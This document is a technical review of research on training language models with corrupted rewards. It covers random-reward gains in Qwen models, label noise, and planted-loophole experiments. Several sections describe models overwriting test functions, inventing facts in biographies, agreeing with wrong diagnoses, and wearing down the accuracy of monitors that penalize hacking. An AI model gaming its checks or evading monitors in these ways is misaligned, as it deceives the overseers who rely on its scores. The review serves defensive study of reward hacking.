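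Retraining a judge on known triggers offers narrower protection, since a new search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judges in 9 to 31 percent of cases. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested any defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

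## Training on rewards that carry no information

Some Qwen models get better at mathematics even when the reward is random. A model that improves under a corrupted reward may therefore have learned nothing from that reward. Training may instead have strengthened a habit the model already had, or helped it recall answers from its earlier training data. All three of the usual runs are subject to these effects, so comparing the runs can't show how much the effects alone would have improved the model.

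A fourth run keeps the model, data and training procedure the same but rewards each response at random, regardless of the answer. This is the case J = 0, in which random errors should have no systematic effect. If the model still reliably improves, the improvement must come from something other than the reward.

### Six rewards, from true to inverted

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO on five rewards and kept everything else the same. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2025) also used an inverted reward. The table shows the gains on MATH-500 in *Spurious Rewards* after 300 training steps, from a starting score of 49.4 percent.

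| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong majority | The same, but only on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with a probability of 50 percent | 21.4 |
| Format-only | Any response with an answer in a box | 13.8 |
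| Inverted | Any wrong answer | – |

Only the random reward carries no information. The format-only reward trains the model to box its answer. The inverted reward carries as much information about correctness as the true one, but with the opposite sign.

The wrong-majority reward is milder than the inverted one because it is given for one particular wrong answer to each problem. Shao and colleagues suggest that this answer is often close to the right one, so the reward can reinforce mostly sound reasoning. The model also has to finish its solution and state an answer to earn the reward.

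The random reward produced 74 percent of the gain from the true reward. It took longer to work than the other rewards, but rewarding 70, 30 or 0.1 percent of responses at random eventually produced gains of 15 to 20 points. When no response earned a reward, the model did not change.

Outside the Qwen family, OLMo2-7B gained substantially only from the true reward, and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained from the true and majority-vote rewards but not from the others. Not every Qwen model shows the effect either. In the programming experiment of Rad and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points when J was zero.

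### Habits and prompts

Shao and colleagues looked at how the model solved problems to find out what the random reward had changed. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 percent of its responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9 percent of these responses right, compared with 28.0 percent of the rest. Training on the random reward raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6 percent.

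Experiments support the view that the model's habit of using Python matters. Before reward training, making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its response with a sentence proposing to use Python raised its score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. Rewarding any response that contained "python" also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but in the arithmetic experiment of Egashira and colleagues, a checker that accepted the same word reduced accuracy almost to zero. Their proposed rule accounts for the difference because the word accompanies better answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which makes its conditional advantage positive.

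Code can't fully explain the gains. When a response also had to avoid Python to earn a reward, the format-only reward stopped helping, but the wrong-majority reward still led to the same MATH-500 score. A reward for avoiding repetition helped too, so the model seems to have several useful behaviors that training can strengthen.

The starting score also depends heavily on the prompt. With a paragraph of Latin placeholder text in the prompt, the untrained model scored 68.8 percent, 2 points below the model trained on random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen models did much better without the official chat template, the fixed text that frames a conversation. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only raised it to the score it could already reach without the template.

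### Whether clipping creates a signal

None of this explains how a random reward could favor one habit over another. Under GRPO, a random reward gives every response an average advantage of zero, so the upward and downward pushes on its probability should cancel out. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping prevents this cancellation.

GRPO can make several updates using the same batch of responses. Clipping limits how far these updates change the probability of each token, the unit of text the model writes. With the usual limit of 0.2, once a token's probability has risen by more than 20 percent, updates can still lower it but can't raise it further, and the reverse holds once it has fallen by more than 20 percent. Clipping therefore pulls tokens back toward their earlier probability.

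The effect of clipping depends on a token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, so clipping can only raise its probability. A token with a probability of 0.02 hits the limit at 0.024, and clipping then lowers its probability. Overall, clipping should favor what the model already tends to write.

Shao and colleagues tested the role of clipping by turning it off directly and by two other methods that allowed only one update per batch, so that no token could reach the clipping limit. Random rewards improved the model consistently with clipping but not on average without it, although some runs without it reached high scores by chance. The two single-update versions made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less opportunity to change the model. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the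 gains from random rewards to clipping and add that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with the same model and training data and got the opposite result. Their runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping could get worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and concluded that clipping provides no useful signal.

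The calculation is weaker evidence than the experiment because it compares sizes rather than averages. Under a random reward, the large unclipped part points in a different direction each time and tends to cancel out over many updates, but a small correction that always pushes toward likely tokens could still add up.

Chen and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how varied the model's responses are, fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so lower entropy alone can't explain the gains.

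### Whether the model remembers the test

Wu and colleagues propose that Qwen saw the test problems during its original training. Random rewards would then help it recall answers it had memorized. To check for this contamination, they gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
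| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose problems are newer than Qwen, the figures were 2.0 percent for Qwen and 1.0 percent for Llama. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 was in Qwen's training data.

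This evidence does not prove that memory caused the gains, so Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with long chains of operations. Because a model can almost never match an answer with many decimals exactly, the true reward rose gradually from 0 to 1 as the model's answer got closer to the correct one. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others.

With the true reward, the model improved steadily, and its average score passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random or wrong-majority rewards, it improved slightly and unreliably on problems with five operations, and not at all on problems with ten. With the inverted reward, performance collapsed.

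Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than mathematical ability. But their clean benchmark also differs from MATH-500 in the kind of problem it contains, and a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long calculations.

The two AIME contests are easier to compare, because their problems are of the same kind and Shao and colleagues tested the same trained models on both. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from true ones. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, the true reward was clearly better than the other four, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each contest has only 30 problems, so differences below about 2 points may be noise. The result is consistent with contamination, but also with Shao and colleagues' suggestion that the newer problems are less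 like anything Qwen had learned.

Simple recall does not easily explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when researchers changed the numbers in familiar problems, so the model had learned methods as well as answers. But it stopped using code when the researchers retold the problem as a different story, which suggests it had tied those methods to familiar wording.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the model and identifies layers that appear to switch it from reasoning to recall. The study treats a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of what the study tries to explain, since a model could also start to solve a problem by using code or a clearer format.

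### Whether strong models benefit more

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, in which the model's strength relative to the training problems decides whether random rewards help. Suppose the model writes G responses to a problem and n of them are right. If each reward counts relative to the group's average, a correct checker gives the right responses a combined advantage of

n(G − n) / G

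before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A random reward gives them zero on average, so the whole amount is lost. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 if eight are right, but only 0.94 if 15 are right. The random variation around this average also shrinks, from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.48.

This can explain why training is steadier for models that already do well, but not why they improve. A smaller loss only means that the model had less left to learn from a correct checker, and the random reward still gives right answers no advantage on average. The formula also gives the same loss when one response out of 16 is right as when 15 are.

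Chen and colleagues used random rewards to train a version of Llama 3.1 that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but training broke down at around step 150. The model also improved with clipping. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose training data may have included MATH-500, did not make similar gains. When the researchers switched to harder training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved, but the stronger Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ still did.

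These results show that the effect isn't limited to the Qwen2.5-Math models and that contamination alone isn't enough to produce it. The effect may still require contamination, since Chen and colleagues note that both the original Llama and the model it imitated show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Testing the trained Llama on newer problems would be more informative.

### What remains in dispute

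The main conflict is over clipping, where two similar experiments gave opposite results. Chen and colleagues say they matched every setting of the earlier experiment except the prompt. Their prompt told the model to put its answer in a box, and they report that the earlier one did not. But Shao and colleagues, who ran the earlier experiment, say they used the official Qwen prompt, which includes this instruction, so it is unclear how the two experiments differed.

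The studies' results also differ for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. It improved with random rewards in the first study, though only after about 100 steps, but did not improve to a similar degree in the second. Oertell and colleagues found that random rewards don't reliably improve reasoning and can make it worse. Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell's group used different training problems, shorter responses, smaller batches and a learning rate one-fifth as large.

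The explanations could all be partly right. Clipping might strengthen whatever responses the model already tends to produce, which could be memorized answers on an old benchmark and a useful method on a new one. To separate the explanations, researchers could train several model families with and without clipping, using the same prompts and many seeds, and test every model on old and new problems of the same kind. No study so far has done all of this.

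### When the wrong labels are right

Another problem with the wrong-majority run is that some of its labels were right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers from the study by Shao and colleagues and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checker did not recognize a right answer written in a different notation.

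Zhu and Kang then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer it could find for each problem, and a program and a second language model compared the supposedly wrong labels with these lists. After they corrected the second model's instructions twice, a manual check of 100 cases found no errors, which puts the error rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence. They removed 16.4 percent of the labels, leaving 12,769 problems. Mistakes by GPT-5 Pro do little harm, since wrongly removing a label only makes the dataset smaller.

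They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned labels and compared it with three other runs:

- Compared with training on correct labels, its score was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC.
- Compared with the format-only reward, it did about as well or worse, by 1.2 to 5.6 points.
- Compared with the untrained model, it did better on average when it had one attempt per problem, but up to 6.1 points worse when it had several and only needed one to be right.

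The last result suggests that the model became more consistent without becoming able to solve more problems. It also earned 149 percent more reward during training than the model trained on correct labels. The wrong labels were mistakes Qwen already tended to make, so they were easy to learn.

Zhu and Kang conclude that correct labels had inflated the earlier result. This is plausible, but the gap on MATH-500 grew only from 5.0 points in the first study to 9.0 in theirs, and they also used a learning rate ten times as high. A run on the uncleaned labels with their settings would show how much of the increase came from the cleaning. Their criticism doesn't apply to the random reward, which uses no labels.

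In another run, they replaced each correct answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, and the model ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained score. This differs from a random reward, which right and wrong answers receive equally often, because a random label almost never rewards the right answer and keeps rewarding the same wrong one whenever the problem comes up.

Performance also fell when only some of the labels were wrong. The drop grew from 1.5 points with 10 percent of labels wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong. With half the labels wrong, none of five modified versions of GRPO made up the drop.

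The pattern also held for real mistakes. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the 62 percent that had errors. Across five models, training on the corrected examples gave scores 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the originals. The test set was also corrected, so errors in it could not hide the difference.

### What a claim of robustness needs

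Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a random reward raises its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, and training on the true reward raises it by 29.1. Suppose a new method trains the same model on a badly corrupted reward and gains 23 points. At most 1.6 of the 7.7 points that separate the random and true rewards can be credited to what the method learned from its reward, and even that difference could be due to the choice of seed. Without the random-reward comparison, the method would seem to achieve 79 percent of the possible improvement.

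A claim that training tolerates a corrupted reward needs four things besides the usual runs. The first is the score of the untrained model, measured with several prompts, since a poor prompt can make almost any training look successful. The second is a run with a random reward and otherwise identical settings, repeated with several seeds because its results vary widely. *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a standard control in the lay summary for its 2026 conference version. The third is a run on a model from at least one other family. The fourth is a test on a benchmark newer than the model, preferably with the same kind of problem as the original benchmark. If the experiment uses wrong labels, the experimenters also have to check that the labels are wrong.

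When Lv and colleagues flipped the reward on half of all questions, it carried no information about which answers were right, and training failed. This makes it more likely that their Qwen model learned from the reward when they flipped it on 40 percent. Their Llama model tolerated much less flipping, so the result may not extend beyond Qwen.

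## Training language models with and without a loophole

Flipped verdicts and random rewards give researchers exact control over a model's training signal, but neither requires the model to find a flaw for itself, as the agent in the boat race did. To study that situation in language models, researchers train the same model separately in two versions of an environment, one with a single known loophole and one without it. Training with the loophole provides the corrupted-reward run, and training without it serves as the true-reward run.

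### Removing a loophole or replacing the reward

In the gridworlds, the true-reward run used a separate reward function, which could give any state a different value. Removing a loophole usually changes the reward much less. For example, a program might earn 3 points for passing a set of tests, with a flaw that lets the model substitute its own tests. Fixing the flaw changes the reward only for responses that substitute the tests, so training runs with and without the flaw can diverge only through those responses.

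The comparison measures only the harm from the loophole, because the copy without it may still have other flaws. If the tests miss certain bugs, for example, both copies reward programs with those bugs, and comparing the runs doesn't reveal the error.

### Three tasks with a switch

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on three such tasks. They used GRPO, with 16 responses to each of 16 prompts per step, and repeated every setting with ten seeds. They tuned the training settings on the coding task and used the same ones for all three tasks.

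| Task | Reward without the loophole | What the loophole changes |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 points for passing every test, 0.5 for code that compiles | The prompt names the test function, and the model can overwrite that function |
| Medical chat | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer | Each patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time, and agreeing with a wrong one earns 0.5 |
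| Biography | Equal weight for correctness, detail and quality | Detail counts double |

The three tasks do not isolate the effect of the loophole equally well. In the biography task, doubling a weight changes the score of every biography, so this task comes closer than the others to replacing the reward. In the other two, the prompt changes along with the reward. A third version of the coding task, with a prompt that named the test function but with the function protected, would separate the effects of these two changes.

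The prompt alone probably causes little of the hacking. *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 post by the same researchers, describes an earlier version of the coding task. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of responses. After 200 steps of training with the loophole, it hacked in about 79 percent, compared with about 0 percent after training without the loophole.

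### What each run isolates

Wong and colleagues try to reduce hacking by adding a monitor that flags suspected hacks during training. In the standard setup, each flagged response loses as many points as a correct solution earns. The table lists the runs on the coding task.

| Run | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Before training | The model's initial ability and its initial rate of hacking |
| No loophole | What the model learns when it has to solve the problems |
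| Loophole, no intervention | The harm from the loophole, compared with the run without it |
| Penalty from true labels | What a penalty can achieve when the monitor makes no mistakes |
| Simulated monitor, 90% or 70% accurate | The effect of more frequent random errors |
| Simulated monitor, 50% accurate | The effect of a penalty that carries no information |
| Realistic monitor | The effect of errors that may follow a pattern |

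The simulated monitors start from the true labels and flip a random share of them. The realistic monitors have no access to those labels. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other is a judge, a larger language model that reads the response.

A coding run counts as hacked if exploits outnumber correct answers, or if the share of correct answers falls below half the untrained model's share. The researchers measure coding ability with the loophole closed, so hacking can't raise that score.

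In the 2025 post, models trained with the loophole and a penalty based on true labels became better programmers than models trained without the loophole, so the run without a loophole is not a strict upper limit on performance. The researchers suggest that something like hacking may occur even without the loophole, or that hacking may go along with poor reasoning, but they haven't tested either idea.

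Accurate labels don't guarantee success either. When the researchers dropped every true hack from training instead of penalizing it, the model still hacked in four of ten seeds. Their label covered only responses that overwrote the test function without solving the problem. Responses that overwrote the function and also solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so training continued to reinforce overwriting.

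### When the loophole run gets the better true score

The biography task shows how much the choice of true reward matters. Correctness is the share of a biography's claims that a Wikipedia article supports, and detail is the number of claims, capped at 15. The total weights all three parts equally and subtracts a small penalty for very simple prose.

| Run | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Total |
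|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| No loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 | at most 1.40 |
| Loophole, no intervention | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.46 |
| Loophole, best judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.25 |

The model trained with the loophole scored higher on the total than the model trained without it, even though the total is the reward in the copy without the loophole. A recovery fraction based on the total would therefore have a negative denominator. The best judge almost eliminated hacking but appears to have made the model worse.

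A false claim adds as much to the detail score as a true one, so Wong and colleagues identify hacking from the separate parts of the score, as a detail score above 0.70 with a correctness score below 0.20. This definition matches what a reader would want from a biography better than the total does. The run without the loophole is also open to doubt, because that model stopped short of the highest total it could have reached, and more training might have taught it to invent facts too.

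### Random errors and errors a model can learn

On the coding task, the simulated monitors with 90 and 70 percent accuracy prevented hacking and preserved coding ability at least as well as realistic monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training. With the basic probe and judge, the model still hacked in most runs. Its coding ability ended slightly higher than the untrained model's with the judge and slightly lower with the probe.

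This comparison separates how often a monitor errs from whether a model can learn the monitor's errors. The simulated monitors stay equally accurate throughout training, but the judge's accuracy dropped by 43 percent over the three runs in which the researchers tracked it. Egashira and colleagues found the same difference between random and exploitable errors in checkers.

A short calculation shows how much random error a penalty can tolerate. Let s be the share of problems that the model solves when it tries, and a the monitor's accuracy. A successful hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3 with probability a. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 with probability s, and loses 3 whenever the monitor flags it by mistake. The average rewards are

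hacking: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − a)

With a monitor accuracy of a = 0.9 and a solve rate of s = 0.35, hacking earns 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25, the same values that Wong and colleagues report. Honest attempts earn more reward than hacking only if s is greater than 2(1 − a). The model therefore has to solve more than 20 percent of the problems with a 90 percent accurate monitor, and more than 60 percent with a 70 percent accurate one. At 50 percent accuracy, hacking earns more unless the model solves every problem. A model that solves 35 percent of the problems would still gain by hacking under the 70 percent monitor. This monitor did as well as the realistic ones, which suggests that the realistic ones were weak, not that 70 percent accuracy is enough.

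The comparison is also imperfectly matched, because monitors with the same accuracy can make different kinds of errors. The 70 percent monitor catches 70 percent of hacks. In validation tests, the probe was 76 percent accurate but caught only 51 percent of hacks, so hacking would have been worthwhile even if the probe's errors had been random. The judge was 86 percent accurate and caught 67 percent. A simulated monitor with the judge's false positive and false negative rates would be a better control.

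Two of the judges nearly provide such a control. The table compares their error rates before training with the ability of the models trained against them.

| Judge | Accuracy | Hacks caught | Honest responses flagged | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 85.7% | 67.3% | 3.5% | 12.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 85.2% | 67.0% | 4.2% | 19.4% |

The judges' initial error rates were nearly identical, so those rates can't explain the 6.7-point difference. The more capable judge, GLM 5.1, also lost less accuracy during training. This supports Wong and colleagues' conclusion that a monitor's robustness may matter more than its initial accuracy.

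Realistic monitors can work well if they are specific enough. A probe trained on hacks from the coding task suppressed hacking, even on new seeds. But the researchers needed three completed runs with the loophole to collect those hacks, so this approach works only for a loophole that designers have already found.

For the other two tasks, the researchers flagged more responses and replaced hard training problems with easier ones. They also either used a stronger judge or had the probe drop responses instead of penalizing them. In medical chat, these setups lowered the hacking rate by 22 to 23 points, to about the level of the run without the loophole, and reduced ability by at most 1.2 points. For biographies, the improved judge lowered the hacking rate by 86 points, while the improved probe lowered it by only 9.

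### Why harder tasks lead to more hacking

Wong and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with easier training problems and the same test set. The untrained model scored 20 percent on the original training set and 49 percent on the easier one. Without a monitor, the model hacked in every run on the original set and in 60 percent of runs on the easier set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems didn't merely delay the hacking.

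The way GRPO compares responses helps explain this. If a hack is the only rewarded response in a group of 16, its advantage is 3.87. If eight honest solutions earn the same reward, the hack's advantage is only 0.88. Honest successes therefore weaken the reinforcement of the first hacks, and they also reinforce solving the problem.

Easier problems may differ from hard ones in other ways too. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) isolated the supply of honest reward by limiting how many correct responses could contribute to each update. Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B were trained on programming problems with a similar loophole. Both models first tried to overwrite the tests and failed, then turned to honest solutions, and later returned to hacking, this time successfully. The lower the limit on correct responses, the sooner they returned. Without a limit, easier problems kept Phi-4-mini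 from returning to hacking, but not Llama, which solved fewer of them.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs and found that ordering problems from easy to hard made hacking worse. A high initial rate of hacking did not necessarily make hacking dominant sooner. Results also varied widely between seeds. When the researchers used five runs to predict the median onset of hacking in five others with identical settings, the average error was 24 percent. A study with two or three seeds could easily mistake this variation for the effect of a defense.

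*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar effect of difficulty without any training. It tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text games with planted exploits. For most models and games, the hacking rate rose steadily with difficulty.

A task can also be too easy for this kind of experiment. If the untrained model already solved 95 percent of the problems, training without the loophole could add at most 5 percentage points. A defense that stopped all learning would then look almost harmless. Wong and colleagues therefore require a task on which the model can still improve once the loophole is removed.

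### Measuring the true score when the model can change its evaluator

Wu and Tang train models with and without write access to the function that tests their code. The reward rule is the same in either case, so the runs differ in whether the model can rewrite that function. After training, they measure hacking with write access and coding ability without it, so that a model can't inflate its ability score by changing the tests.

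They also ran each defense in the copy without the loophole, as in the fourth run of the 2019 gridworld experiment. The table shows the results for Phi-4-mini, with recovery fractions calculated from the published scores.

| Intervention | Hacking rate after training with access | Problems solved after training with access | Problems solved after training without access | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
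| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 0 |
| Suppression while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 12.6% | 0.35 |
| Penalty from a judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 15.0% | 0.49 |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.0% | 0.77 |

Advantage Modification, Wu and Tang's method, reduces the reward for responses whose internal activations suggest a shortcut. With write access, a model trained with this method scored 3.2 points lower than one trained with neither the method nor write access. Without write access, the method lowered the score by only 0.2 points, so nearly all of the 3.2-point loss comes from the loophole. Wu and Tang attribute the differences among methods without write access to sampling error.

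They chose these two models because both date from before reinforcement learning with checkers became a standard part of training, so any hacking was more likely to come from the experiment than from earlier training. They also tested Qwen3 models, which had such training. Advantage Modification raised Qwen3-4B's score from 11.5 to 20.1 percent, but the recovery fraction is unknown because they report no Qwen3 runs without write access.

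### Two scores from the same code

Another way to isolate the effect of a flawed reward is to score the same response twice. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The observed reward accepts the hinted answer when there is one and the correct answer otherwise. The true reward uses the same code but always accepts the correct answer. Any difference between the two scores must come from which answer the code accepts, not from how it parses the response.

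In one experiment, a language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions given to Qwen3-30B-A3B to increase its observed reward. With the resulting prompt, Qwen chose the hinted answer on 94 percent of the hinted questions. Its observed reward was 0.86 and its true reward was 0.40.

Matching the scores is harder when a judge has to assess the response. In another task, the model links two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticizes its own chain. For the observed reward, GPT-5-mini judges the chain after reading the whole response, so leaving out the criticism can raise the score. The true reward is the average of two parts:

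- GPT-5-mini judges the chain again with the same instructions, but without the commentary.
- GPT-5, a stronger model, checks whether the response contains genuine self-criticism.

Biddulph and Carroll kept the weaker judge for scoring the first part so that the score would be comparable with the observed reward. If they had used GPT-5, the difference between the two could have come from a stricter judge rather than the influence of the commentary. They also checked the judges that detect hacking, and those that detect descriptions of it, against two human annotators. The judges agreed with the annotators on 88 percent of labels, and the annotators agreed with each other on 93 percent.

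Biddulph and Carroll optimized only the observed reward, so their experiments lack a true-reward run, and scoring a response twice doesn't replace one. For the multiple-choice questions, adding this run would only require changing which answer the code accepts.

### Whether planted loopholes resemble real ones

Wong and colleagues based their loopholes on failures described in earlier research. In the 2025 post, they argue that the coding flaw resembles mistakes researchers make. If the tests load before the model's code runs, that code can overwrite them. Nobody tells the model to hack, and a correct solution earns at least as much as an exploit. They think hints and false tests can confuse a model about what its designers want, so a wrong answer may not be a deliberate exploit.

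The multiple-choice task of Biddulph and Carroll doesn't meet this standard, because a correct answer to a hinted question earns nothing. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, also depart from it by training Llama-3.3-70B on problems with incorrect tests and describing the possible exploits in the prompt. This is less of a drawback for them because they wanted to know whether learning to hack changes a model's behavior elsewhere, and they used a copy with the loopholes closed as a control.

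Wu and Tang more modestly present their environment as a stress test that makes hacking easy to observe, not as a typical production system. They acknowledge that removing write access would generally be simpler than their method. The same objection applies to the whole design, since anyone who can build the copy without the loophole could train on that copy instead. The experiments are useful for testing defenses against loopholes that designers haven't found, but only if those loopholes behave like the planted ones.

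*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes models trained to find loopholes in real regulations and in regulations written with planted flaws. Progress on the planted sets leveled off early, once the models had found the known loopholes. With real regulations, models kept adapting as earlier loopholes closed. Models trained on the real regulations also scored higher on the planted sets than models trained on those sets directly, by more than 15 points in the largest case.

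Wong and colleagues also acknowledge that real hacks are likely to be more varied and harder to label than theirs, and that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways. Even in their simpler setting, no intervention fully prevented hacking without reducing performance somewhat.

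## Errors in checkers and training runs already in use

When researchers add errors to a correct checker, they know which verdicts are wrong. A checker already in use has errors that nobody planted, so to measure the damage, researchers need a better checker to stand in for the true reward, and that checker has errors too.

Errors are common in checkers already in use. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 responses that answer checkers had rejected, 38.5 percent of which were correct. Test suites for code more often accept wrong solutions. An automated attacker found a wrong solution that passed the tests on 28.5 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of software repair problems. Neither figure measures how these errors affect a model trained with the checkers.

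### Two test suites for the same tasks

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how natural false positives affect training. The experiment uses MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about 3 tests each, and MBPP+, which has about 105 automatically generated tests per exercise. A wrong program that passes the original tests passes them every time, so the error is systematic.

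Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model, with GRPO in two arms that used the same 250 tasks, 5 random seeds and 400 training steps. The corrupted-reward arm rewarded programs for passing the original tests. The other arm, which stands in for a true-reward run, rewarded them for passing the extended tests. Zhang scored both arms with extended tests on 292 tasks that neither had trained on, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a similar set. Zhang preregistered the tasks, seeds, number of steps and main analysis before any results existed.

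The arm trained on the extended tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead on the held-out tasks, but reward during training was 8.37 points higher in the arm trained on the original tests. The published rates show that this extra reward came from the original tests being looser. In the extended-test arm 50.4 percent of responses were rewarded, compared with 58.8 percent in the original-test arm. The 58.8 percent consisted of 50.0 points from programs that passed both suites and 8.8 points from false positives, meaning programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. The two arms were therefore about equally good at the training tasks.

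### What a non-inferiority test shows

An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that two runs are equal. If it finds no significant difference, the runs may be equal, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. A non-inferiority test instead starts by assuming that the original tests reduced ability by at least a certain amount, called the margin. It rejects this assumption if even a pessimistic estimate of the reduction is below the margin.

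Zhang set the margin at 1.5 points. The average gap was 0.20 points, and the upper end of its one-sided 95 percent interval was 0.75, so the original tests passed. Five other ways of calculating the interval gave upper bounds of 0.70 to 1.07. The same average gap would have failed the test if the seeds had varied enough to raise the bound to 1.8. Passing doesn't show that the arms are equal, because five seeds can't reliably detect a true gap between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

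The margin is also wide relative to the gain from training. Both arms gained 2.3 to 2.9 points over the untrained model on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, an average of about 2 points. A loss of 1.5 points would be three quarters of that gain, and a loss of 0.75 would be more than a third. The experiment therefore rules out a collapse like the one that followed when a checker accepted anything containing "python", but it does not rule out losing a substantial part of the benefit of training.

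### Predicting where reward leaks

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and ran both test suites on them. A task's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extended tests among those that pass the original ones. If 10 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the extended ones, the leakiness is 0.4.

The audit predicted well which tasks would later reward false positives. The rank correlation between measured leakiness and later false positives was 0.80, where 1 means both measures put the tasks in the same order, and 0.79 after accounting for task difficulty. On the 77 tasks with some measured leakiness, 45.9 percent of rewarded responses were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173. About half of all false positives came from 18 of the 250 tasks.

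The correlation is so high partly because the model improved only slightly between the two measurements and the same two suites produced both numbers. If an extended test wrongly rejects a correct program, that program counts as a false positive in the audit and again in training. The audit therefore shows where the suites disagree, but not which is right.

Finding no false positives in a sample also does not guarantee that the checker has none. False positives appeared during training on 74 tasks where the 16 samples had shown none, and a trigger such as "python" can be rare before training and common afterwards.

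The average gap could hide losses on tasks with weak tests, so Zhang also split the held-out MBPP tasks by leakiness. The arm trained on the original tests finished 1.60 points behind on the 47 leaky tasks and almost level on the other 81. This split was not preregistered. Five tasks account for 60 percent of the gap, and in a second model the gap was 1.39 points in the other direction, so the result only justifies another test with more tasks.

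### How many false positives are wrong programs

Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded false positives from the five runs to find out which suite was right. About 48 percent of these programs were actually wrong, with a 95 percent interval of 36 to 61 percent. The interval is wide because the false positives cluster on a few tasks. For most of the rest, the extended tests were faulty, the task was ambiguous, or the program was correct but too slow.

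One exercise is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The expected answers in the extended tests came from a reference solution with a bug, so the expected answer for "Aaa" is 0 when it should be 1. Of the 102 extended tests for this task, 48 have a wrong expected answer. Another exercise is to check whether the brackets in an expression balance. One extended test uses an empty string, which the task never mentions, and 60 of the 81 false positives for this task failed only that test.

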